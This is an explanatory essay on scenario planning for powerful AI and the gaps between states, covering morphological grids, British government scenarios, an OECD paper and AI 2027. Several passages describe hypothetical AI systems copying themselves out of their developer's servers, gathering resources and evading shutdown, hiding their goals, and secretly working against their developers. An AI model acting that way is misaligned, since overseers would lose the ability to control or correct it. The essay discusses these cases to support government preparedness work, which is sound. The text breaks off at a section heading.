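# Scenarios of powerful AI built from the technology, and the capability gaps they show between states

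## How scenarios differ from forecasts, and what a capability gap is

Scenario planning means preparing for the future by working through several ways it might go, without first deciding which is likely. Armed forces and companies have used it since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their scenarios start from the technology: what AI systems can do, what it takes to build and run them, and how they spread. "Technology-grounded" is a convenient description of these methods, not the name of an established school.

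A planner can ask when AI R&D will be automated, meaning that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The answer would be a date or a probability. The planner can also ask what one state could do that another could not if this happened, which calls for something closer to an inventory of which governments could use such systems, which would depend on a foreign supplier, and which could shut down a data centre in an emergency. Somebody with no opinion about the date can still draw up that inventory.

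Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, give governments similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They recommend asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The paper contains no new evidence, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers checked, so its value lies in the literature it brings together.

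### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or when, usually with a probability or a date. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, shows how much estimates can depend on the exact claim. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference is reasonable, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues add that changing the framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

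A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans and do not present it as the expected outcome. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) sets out the tests that practitioners apply to scenarios. A scenario must be plausible, meaning that it could happen, but it need not be likely. It must also bear on the decision at hand, challenge what the organisation already expects, and be internally consistent. The paper illustrates inconsistency with a simplified oil crisis in which an embargo stays in force after the cartel behind it has split up. An AI counterpart would be a country that has lost its supply of advanced chips and has no stockpile, yet goes on training the largest models in the world. Finally, the scenarios in a set must differ in structure rather than being variations on a single story.

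Scenarios are most useful under deep uncertainty, when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) and RAND's undated summary of the approach, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, also include disagreement about how to value the outcomes. AI fits this description well. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points to a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records argued for months about threats to human survival. The organisers rewarded them for persuading each other, but the two groups still did not converge on the questions about AI risk. Planners may therefore wait a long time for an agreed probability.

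### Why planners in defence and energy turned to scenarios

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the use of scenarios to Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn had no series of past nuclear wars to estimate from, so he wrote out different paths to a war with the Soviet Union. He convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much worse than others. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an undated text from the research body that Kahn later founded, describes scenarios as artificial case histories that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Writing one also forces the analyst to deal with details that an abstract discussion would skip. Critics complained that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. The Hudson Institute text replies that a scenario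 is not a predictive device, and that critics should object to particular scenarios rather than to the method. This is fair up to a point, but a government can waste just as much money on an unrealistic scenario even if nobody called it a prediction. One way to avoid unrealistic scenarios is to start from what a technology physically requires.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the large shifts, when a company most needs them. Forecasts had worked at the oil company Shell, and its planning system looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. But Shell's own long-range studies suggested that oil would become a sellers' market. Wack's team then compared the oil each producing country had with the income it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil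 and plenty of use for the income, so none had a good reason to pump as much as the forecasts required. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers a set of scenarios that included a supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, but for most purposes it was enough that Shell had prepared for the event. Wack was describing his own department's work, but he also reported that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acted on the scenarios.

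### The technical factors

Wack's method depended on finding "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the river can tell from the rain that something extraordinary will reach the cities downstream within days. People who build technology-grounded scenarios look for similar elements in AI. They can predict hardware with some confidence, but the other factors with much less.

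Compute is the processing power used to train AI models and to run them. Training compute limits who can build a leading model, while the compute available for running models limits how many copies a country can put to work and how long each copy can spend on a hard problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 independent experts, describes large gains from letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A state could therefore have an excellent model but too few chips to run it widely. Compute is also housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so it is the factor that a government can most easily count, tax, restrict or switch off within its own borders.

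Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more out of the same compute. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks, although larger initial training runs still help. This matters to states because a country that is short of chips can close part of the gap with better methods. The country with more chips can adopt the same methods once it learns of them, so the net effect on the gap is hard to predict.

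Automated AI R&D could speed up all other progress in software. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows down before 2030, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically, for example because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A state whose companies automated AI research first might gain a lead over other states, which might not notice for some time. Sarma and colleagues point out that developers can best see how much of their own research AI is doing, while outsiders have to guess from indirect signals. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand: if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners who had assumed slow progress should revise their assumptions. A signpost is an observable event of this kind, agreed in advance as a reason to revise a plan.

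An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Publication gives a capable model to states that could never have paid to train it, and no government can recall the copies. Governments outside the leading group value this access. In his foreword to the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness of models essential for India and the Global South. In the same sentence he asks for fair access to compute, which is sensible because published parameters do little for a country without the hardware to run them.

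Theft has a similar effect without the developer's consent. The parameters of a trained model are data, and a thief who copies them gets the product of an expensive training run. A rival can also copy a model less directly, by training its own model on the first one's answers. Either way, a state that relies on a secret model keeps its advantage only as long as the developer's security holds. The thief still needs compute, and data centres stay where they were built, while parameters and methods can cross a border in an afternoon. Many disagreements about the future balance between countries depend on how much weight a planner gives to compute and how much to parameters and methods.

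### Two kinds of capability, and two gaps

The word "capability" can be confusing here because people use it for both machines and governments. An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A state capability is something a government can do, such as detecting an incident or shutting down a data centre. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes each state capability as a function and a target, such as containing a deployed model or containing the compute on which it runs. This format is useful because it replaces vague claims like "we are ready for AI" with specific ones that can be checked, such as whether a government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer tonight.

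The technical gap is the difference between countries in AI models, computing power or access to them. Suppose companies in one country train leading models in domestic data centres, and another country's ministries rent those models over the internet. The second country may do well for years, but it loses the models as soon as the supplier, or the supplier's government, stops the service. Usage figures give a rough idea of how uneven the starting point is. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the share of people using AI at over half in some countries, and at probably less than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But usage is a poor measure of national strength, because a population can use AI every day without its government controlling any of it.

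The preparedness gap is the difference between the capabilities a government would need in a scenario and those it has. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud machines. They ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and which legal powers the government would need to stop it, such as access to the cloud provider or the power to order a shutdown. Each question without an answer is part of the gap, and finding the gap doesn't require estimating how likely the event is.

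A country can be ahead on one gap and behind on the other. For example, the escaped model might belong to a company in a country with the best AI industry in the world, where no agency has the authority to make a cloud provider act and officials learn about the escape from the news. A neighbouring country might train no large models but have an office on call day and night, a law that covers emergency shutdowns, and staff who have rehearsed this kind of incident. If the copy turns up on servers there, the neighbour's government can switch them off within the hour, while the technical leader is still looking for someone with the authority to order a shutdown. The two gaps are still connected, because the neighbour may need help from the leader's engineers to recognise what is running on those servers.

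The size of a preparedness gap also depends on the scenario. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country prepared for influenza and did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could pass on, as they did with COVID-19. An influenza scenario would have made the British gap look much smaller than it turned out to be. To compare two governments fairly, a planner has to assess both against the same set of scenarios, preferably a varied one.

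Comparisons of states' actual capabilities are still scarce. Mengesha and colleagues identify the capabilities that states would need in their scenarios, but leave auditing what governments actually have to future work. Sarma and colleagues place comparisons of national AI capabilities outside their scope. Claims that a particular country is ahead or behind therefore need evidence from other sources.

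### Three ways of building the scenarios

Planners can combine assumptions through morphological analysis, in which they list the possible values of several factors, form the combinations and remove the inconsistent ones. They can follow one path from a single set of technical assumptions, describing step by step what would happen. Or they can assume that an AI system has a particular capability and ask what states could do with it or against it.

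The difference between these approaches is old. Kahn wrote scenarios as sequences of events. Millett credits Wack and Ian Wilson of General Electric with changing the meaning of "scenario" to an alternative future state, however the world might get there. A sequence of events shows how one decision closes off the next, while a set of end states covers more possibilities but gives less detail about how each would come about.

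People who build scenarios disagree about whether to assign them probabilities. Kahn and Wack refused to, because a number makes a scenario look like a forecast. Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, thinks that assigning probabilities forces people to explain judgements they would otherwise keep to themselves. Mengesha and colleagues do not weight their scenarios by probability and instead look for robust decisions, which do acceptably well across many scenarios.

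They also differ on how much a technical lead matters. If automated AI R&D speeds up its own progress, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up. But the same lead may matter very little if the model's parameters leak or a competitor publishes a model nearly as good. Even a lasting lead gives a state power only once companies, ministries and armies put the technology to use.

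## Combining technical assumptions into many possible worlds

Whether a lead in AI lasts may depend on automated AI R&D, leaked or published models, and agreements between governments. A planner who does not know how any of these will turn out can use morphological analysis to consider them together.

Users of this method value its coverage. Someone who writes a single story about the future tends to start from what they already expect, and may never consider, for example, slow technical progress combined with a tense rivalry between the great powers. A grid of combinations includes that world whether or not they expect it. The method also makes planners write down their assumptions, so a ministry that disagrees with one can change it and see which worlds result. Governments also value the method because shared scenarios would make departments' long-term plans more consistent with each other.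 In her foreword to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use its five scenarios as a shared baseline.

The analyst lists the factors that matter and the values each could take, then forms every combination. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, worlds. That is too many to examine one by one, so the analyst looks for small groups of values that cannot occur together. Nine factors make 36 pairs, each with four possible settings, so checking every pair takes 144 short checks. Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of all the worlds, and ruling out a triplet removes an eighth. Finally, the analyst sorts the remaining worlds into a few groups and writes a scenario for each.

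Researchers had applied related methods to AI before the current projects. In a 2022 study, Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of different AI developments, as a basis for building alternative futures. A few years earlier, Ross Gruetzemacher had grouped several techniques under the name "scenario mapping". These techniques represent technologies and events as a network, with links showing what leads to what, whereas a morphological grid shows only which things can be true together. Gruetzemacher's own version also included probabilistic dates, which brings it closer to forecasting.

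### Nine questions about the future

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) and published an unusually full account of the process. It chose the method partly because Norwegian security planners had used it successfully and partly because it can handle more than two dimensions.

The Centre's staff started with 25 parameters that could each change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. They kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. Three concern the technology and its safety: whether AI agents can reliably do common office tasks, whether guardrails on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, and whether anyone has found a method of "scalable alignment", which would keep AI systems pursuing their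 developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. The other six relate more directly to the balance between states.

| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents could speed up the whole process of AI R&D at least threefold, even if nobody uses them that way |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese developer |
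| Clear front-runner | One developer (a company, a government or a group of governments) is at least one year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can obtain the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US-China race | Both governments have launched big projects, for example investments above $10 billion or nationalisations, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
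| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts the development of the most powerful models |

Thresholds like these are helpful because people who disagree about the future can still agree on whether something has happened. Some are much easier to check than others. The Centre took Grok 3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest training run completed in 2024, so the open-weight threshold is roughly twice that size. An outsider could estimate whether a published model passes it. There is no comparable measure of how many months one country's developers are ahead of another's. Because the answer has to be yes or no, an American lead of eleven months also counts the same as a lead of one month.

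The Centre also set aside some factors that matter a great deal to states. These include whether AI companies' security can stop non-state thieves from stealing algorithmic secrets and model weights, and whether a Chinese invasion, blockade or quarantine of Taiwan cuts off the supply of AI chips. The Centre classed these as upstream causes that act through parameters already on the list. For example, if China catches up by stealing American secrets, the grid records a narrow lead, just as it would if a Chinese laboratory had simply done good research. This is a sensible way to keep the grid small, but it loses information about the preparedness gap, because a government would need very different capabilities in the two cases.

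### From 512 worlds to 210

The Centre's staff published four rules for discarding worlds. Applying them one after another to the 512 combinations gives the following count.

| Combination that the rule discards | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| US-China race without automated AI R&D | 128 | 384 |
| No scalable alignment and no automated AI R&D | 64 | 320 |
| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | 40 | 280 |
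| Powerful open-weight models with one of the two settings for guardrails | 70 | 210 |

The alignment rule would remove 128 worlds on its own, but the race rule has already removed half of them. The order of the rules affects the numbers in the middle column but not the final total of 210 worlds.

The rules also make automated AI R&D more common. It happens in half of the original 512 worlds but in 168 of the remaining 210 (80%), because two of the rules discard only worlds without it. These shares don't measure how likely automated AI R&D is. However, anyone who drew worlds at random would get it far more often from the remaining list than from the full one, which matters for projects that sample scenarios from binary axes, as Mengesha and colleagues do in their crisis-planning pilot.

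Some of the discarded worlds are possible, because governments can race towards something they do not have yet. The United States and the Soviet Union started competing to build a moon rocket before either had a working one. The Centre for Future Generations justifies the race rule by arguing that AI would probably not become a top national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. But by the Centre's definition, two $10 billion projects with the right motive would be enough for a race, and governments could fund those without having automated researchers.

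The alignment rule is better understood as a way of merging duplicates. The Centre reasons that alignment matters less if AI systems never become very capable, so there is little point in keeping two versions of each such world. But the rule deletes the version in which nobody has solved scalable alignment. Taken literally, this means that AI research can only stall in worlds where researchers have found a way to align systems far more capable than any they can build. A planner can ignore the alignment label in these worlds, but a computer program working from the list would process it like any other.

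### Does the grid have room for a Chinese lead?

The explanation of the rule about front-runners contains a wording mistake. It defines a narrow US lead as at least one year, while the Centre's table of parameters defines it as less than one year. The rule only makes sense with the table's definition. If an American company is a year ahead of all its competitors, it is also a year ahead of the Chinese ones, so the American lead cannot be under a year. The exception for a multilateral agreement also makes sense, because an international consortium could be well ahead of everyone while American and Chinese developers remained close to each other.

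If a Chinese company is 18 months ahead of the best American one, the answer to the narrow-lead question is "yes" on a literal reading, because the American developer is not a year ahead. With that answer, a clear front-runner and no agreement, the rule deletes this world, even though it is consistent. All 40 worlds that the rule removes in the count could describe a Chinese front-runner. The only worlds with a clear Chinese front-runner that survive are those in which China has joined the US and the EU in a binding agreement to restrict AI development. A Chinese lead of six months would survive without an agreement, but the grid would record it the same way as an American lead of six months.

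Perhaps the Centre meant that a narrow lead must be between zero and one year. The answer for a world with a Chinese front-runner would then be "no", and that world would stay in the grid. But the answer would also be "no" when the United States is three years ahead, so the grid would give American and Chinese dominance the same label. For a comparison between states, this is arguably worse than deleting the world with the Chinese front-runner.

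Adding a third answer, "China is ahead", would solve the problem and increase the number of worlds at the start from 512 to 768. This easy repair is possible only because the Centre published its definitions and rules. A single narrative in which the United States happened to lead would contain the same assumption, but nothing would draw attention to it.

The rule about open-weight models contradicts itself as well. The Centre says it left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, but the pair of values printed beside this explanation would instead remove the worlds in which guardrails fail. Either version removes 70 worlds, so the error doesn't show in the total of 210. The explanation is probably right, since the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents the finished scenarios, includes an ending in which a research collective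 breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model and hackers then use uncensored versions of it in a wave of automated attacks. Even then, the guardrails parameter is an imperfect measure of open-weight misuse, because it covers closed models and biological design tools, and someone can misuse an open-weight model while the guardrails on every closed one hold.

The Centre says it left out the peaceful open-weight worlds because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought them unlikely. That may suit a European policymaker who worries about cyberattacks. But for a country that cannot afford to train its own models, a world in which good models are free and cause no disaster is one of the best available, and a planner there would want to know what the country would need in order to benefit. Countries with enough chips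 to run the models would gain far more than countries without them. Leaving these worlds out makes that technical gap between states harder to see, in the kind of world the Indian minister hoped for when he called for responsible openness.

### From 210 worlds to ten endings

The Centre wanted no more than about ten scenarios, so that readers could cope with them. Its staff picked the situations they regarded as essential and asked whether changing the remaining parameters would alter the story much. One was escalating competition between the United States and China, with automated AI R&D, a marginal American lead and no treaty. Of the 210 surviving worlds, 12 fit this description. They differ on whether open-weight models are available and whether alignment works, among other things. The staff kept a variation only if it changed the decisions a government would face.

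This step has no formula, and another team could have sorted the same worlds differently. The Centre asked a group of 20 experts to challenge its drafts. It left out people with direct industry ties, though its advisers included members of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the single-path scenario *AI 2027*. The experts changed the results considerably. The Centre's staff had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, until some experts described a long standoff in which states act more cautiously. The published Arms Race scenario can therefore end in "Hot War", which includes an invasion of Taiwan, or in "Multipolar World". Later, the success of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's led the Centre to rewrite an ending of its Take-off scenario so that more countries take part in developing AI.

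The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and becomes a useful but narrow tool. In Big AI, a few companies come to dominate. In Diplomacy, a major incident slows development. In Arms Race, governments compete through state-backed projects, and in Take-off, AI research accelerates itself. The Centre introduces these to readers by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. It had chosen morphological analysis to get beyond two axes, but its introduction uses only two. They are easier to remember than nine parameters, but a reader who sees only them won't learn about the assumptions behind the worlds left out.

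In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. Growth slows in every scenario as power, chips and data run short. The Centre warns that capability does not grow in proportion to compute, so a government that counted its rivals' data centres could still have trouble telling which scenario it was in.

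### Five worlds for the British government

The Government Office for Science began in 2023 with a smaller grid. It identified five critical uncertainties, factors that are very important and very uncertain, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The Office removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that seemed most diverse and informative. Over 70 experts contributed to the work. The Office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also includes findings on how members of the public perceived the scenarios.

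For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science scores six uncertainties on five-point scales. This allows 15,625 combinations, and the Office has not published a new analysis ruling any out. It kept the same broad method and most of the earlier themes, rewrote all the narratives using new evidence, and tested them in workshops and peer review. The table gives the scores from the narratives. Higher scores mean more displacement or wider distribution, for example, so a 5 for displacement means many people lose their jobs, and a 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

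| World | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Who leads in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | The US, narrowly |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | American, European and Chinese developers compete |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Several US companies |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Two US companies |
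| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | A US public-private partnership, with China close behind |

The scale is relative to what the Office considers plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, which can write nearly all code and run many digital workflows but struggle with open-ended work. The relative scale also makes it risky to compare scores between editions. The 2023 world "AI Wild West" had a capability score of 3, and its successor, Open Frontier, has a 1. The Office lowered the score to show that progress slows in this world, but the AI in Open Frontier is not necessarily weaker than the AI in "AI Wild West".

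Other changes reflect new judgements about how the factors fit together. Peer reviewers persuaded the Office to separate job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. The Office raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the world of mass job losses, since losses on that scale would require many firms to use AI. Two of the old worlds involved AI systems escaping their operators' intentions, so the Office merged them into Take-Off. It replaced the lost world with Augmented Growth, in which people keep most of their jobs and allied countries agree on safety standards. The Office added this world to balance risks with opportunities. That is a fair aim for a set of test cases, but the number of good and bad worlds therefore reflects what the Office wanted to test and doesn't indicate whether the future will be good or bad.

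The British worlds include a combination much like the one that the Centre's race rule excludes. In Open Frontier, technical progress slows and AI systems speed up research without fully automating it. But international tensions are high, the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres, and conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. The two exercises define automation differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, Open Frontier suggests that a set of scenarios about states should include rivalry without automated AI R&D.

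None of the five worlds puts China ahead at the technical frontier in 2030. The Office says that slower progress makes a Chinese lead more likely in the following decade, since China has more energy and manufacturing capacity. In Open Frontier, Chinese systems are already the default in most countries outside the US and Europe. A planner studying what happens after a Chinese breakthrough in 2029 would have to write a separate scenario.

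### Using the worlds to look for gaps

The Office left out any policy that the British government might adopt, so that departments could add their own and see what changes. Someone can find out what Britain lacks by taking a capability and asking in which worlds it would be useful.

Domestic data centres, for example, would help a great deal in Augmented Growth, where demand for AI exceeds grid and computing capacity, and in Transformation Economy, where British firms rent capacity in continental Europe and much of the profit goes abroad. In Slow Burn they would be a poor investment, because a shortage of compute isn't what holds back adoption. In Take-Off the main difficulty is getting access to the models, and British data centres would not bring that access sooner. The US government has exclusive access to the best systems at first, gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners limited access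 several months later, and allows a public release several months after that.

More surprisingly, the same exercise shows that Britain would want a team that can detect and shut down a dangerous AI system whether progress slowed down or took off. In Take-Off, the leading system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure. But even Open Frontier, which has the lowest capability score, has AI systems that gather resources and evade shutdown after their operators lose control of them. A government that relied on a forecast of slow progress could easily conclude that it didn't need such a team. The team's job would differ between the two worlds, because the damage is visible in Open Frontier, while the system in Take-Off is good at looking harmless.

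Dependence on other countries changes in a similar way. In Transformation Economy, Britain depends on American companies, and its foreign policy may affect its access. In Open Frontier it has more suppliers, but countries around the world rely on Chinese systems and inherit any security weaknesses in them. Replacing an American supplier with cheap open-weight models would reduce Britain's dependence on American companies but could well increase its dependence on Chinese systems.

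### Four paths defined by what AI can do

Scenarios can also cover the range to 2030 without morphological analysis. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) lay out four paths that differ only in how the technology itself progresses. They do not give the paths probabilities, and they conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out.

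If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025 and need a lot of help from people. If it slows, they make good assistants for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. If it continues, they can do many computer-based professional tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work, while robots still mostly lag behind. The paper describes each path using nine OECD indicators, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is human-level performance. Systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

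Progress might also be uneven, so each path has two variants. On the path of continued progress, for example, AI is forgetful in one variant and confined to digital work in the other. Such differences could matter to states. An army that plans to use autonomous vehicles would gain much less from AI that works well only on a computer, while an intelligence agency might be barely affected.

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues uses information up to October 2025, and part of its lowest path is already out of date. To illustrate a stall, it assumes that the length of tasks AI could complete would double from its level at the time and then stop growing. In software engineering, AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a human expert about four hours, succeeding at least half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI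 systems can do on their own, put the figure at 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the paper describes, so a government using this path as its cautious case should raise the starting point.

The British scenarios use the same three trajectories to 2030 as the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, and the OECD paper adds the possibility that progress stops. This agreement should not count as independent confirmation, because the projects shared advisers and the people involved talked to each other. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for discussions and input. Hobbs was also one of the experts who reviewed or advised on the British scenarios, and he and Docherty both contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' work.

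The OECD study alone cannot show a gap between states, because its paths describe only what the most advanced systems can do, not who owns them or which countries have the chips to run them. The paths are more useful as an input for a planner, who can take one and ask what changes if a single country controls the best systems, if everyone can download them, or if they are available only to allies.

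### The trouble with choosing the axes

A grid of scenarios covers only the parameters chosen for it, even though including every combination can make it look exhaustive. The Centre's nine parameters include the American lead over China and a race between the two, but not whether Brazil or Nigeria could obtain enough compute to run a good model, so none of the 512 worlds covers that question.

Links between the axes also cause problems. The Government Office for Science advises that axes should be independent, but it lists many connections among its own six. For instance, it expects higher capability to come with more concentrated development, because the best systems require so much data and compute. This is plausible, and it probably explains why none of its worlds combines a take-off with several countries at the frontier. If the assumption is wrong, the Office has left out an important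 world, in which several governments have very powerful AI and none has a commanding lead. The Office also generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption, though it concedes that law, culture or a shortage of compute could keep adoption low however good the technology becomes.

People who use these scenarios reply that the axes are a starting point and that anyone can replace them. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, for example, treated high capability as given and redefined the other axes to suit its own work. "Access" meant whether the health system has the infrastructure and skills to deploy AI on a large scale, and "global cooperation" included whether Britain builds or buys its AI. The department applied these axes to the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each one further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators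 and others about whether the results were credible.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the axes are too general. A comparison between states should cover whether a country builds or buys its AI and whether its hospitals can deploy it, and the original axes barely touched on either. But by taking advanced AI for granted, the department left out both of the worlds in which progress slows. The exercise therefore couldn't explore what happens to a health service that reorganises itself around AI systems that prove too unreliable for the job, or to one that comes to depend on cheap open-weight models in a world full of cyberattacks.

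Outside reviewers can catch some omissions, as they did when they told the Centre that an arms race need not end in war. But they can only suggest factors they know about, and adding every suggestion soon becomes impractical because each new yes-or-no parameter doubles the number of worlds. A more modest remedy is to keep a list of the discarded parameters and worlds with the finished scenarios and review it when the evidence changes. For anyone comparing states, a Chinese front-runner and a peaceful spread of open-weight models would be good ones to review first.

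## Following one technical path in detail

A planner using the Centre for Future Generations' grid can set the multilateral safety agreement to "yes" without asking how Washington would find out if Beijing cheated, but someone writing a story with dated events has to answer that question before the two governments sign.

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, found this problem in one of its own drafts and describes it in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Its staff wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of it did not exist yet. So they added a crash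 programme to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed their real-world policy priorities.

Dates matter because verification technology takes time to develop. If it needs three years and the superhuman coder is two years away, governments that start today will finish a year too late. A grid can't show this because it records only whether the agreement and the coder exist.

Asking what happens next also exposes plans that stop too early. Many American strategies amount to beating China to AGI. The AI Futures Project, borrowing a question from the writer Gwern, asks what the United States would do with its lead if it won and China were a year behind. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology to China or just enjoy the economic growth. Each option requires different state capabilities, so an official can't tell from "win the race" what to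 prepare.

Another test in the project is whether everyone in a story is doing what best serves their interests. If China would gain by breaking a treaty, the writer has to explain why China complies. A commenter on the post pointed out that governments sometimes act on ego or whim, but the project allows for this if the writer gives the reason. The project treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement for a policy, like the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client can reject firms without a blueprint but still has to choose among the rest.

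### How the authors built *AI 2027*

The group's best-known story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until late 2027, when AI systems are about to surpass people at everything.

The chain begins with compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. OpenBrain builds much larger data centres and trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many. The company focuses on making Agent-1 good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research can move faster than its competitors. Each model then helps develop the next.

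| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's best system can do | Speed of algorithmic progress (1 = no help from AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Speed up coding and other research tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all coding better than the best human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with people giving high-level feedback | 10 |
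| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 |

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks and each additional coder adds less. By June it is ten times as fast. But better algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress, and growth in compute, which accounts for the rest, has not sped up. Overall AI progress is therefore about five times as fast as normal.

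AI 2027 dates the milestones after the superhuman coder by estimating how long people alone would take to reach each one, then shortening that time according to how much the AI systems would help. If Agent-3 helps less than expected, every later system would therefore arrive later than forecast. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. It treats 2027 as much less certain and says that year's events could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

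They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies involved, and on feedback from more than 100 people.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them, but the evidence is inconclusive and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The authors first wrote the ending they found most plausible, in which OpenBrain races ahead and, as Semafor puts it, humanity doesn't make it. They then wrote a more hopeful one, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The second ending is their best guess at how that outcome might come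 about, and they do not endorse all the choices in it.

### Compute, theft and a two-month lead

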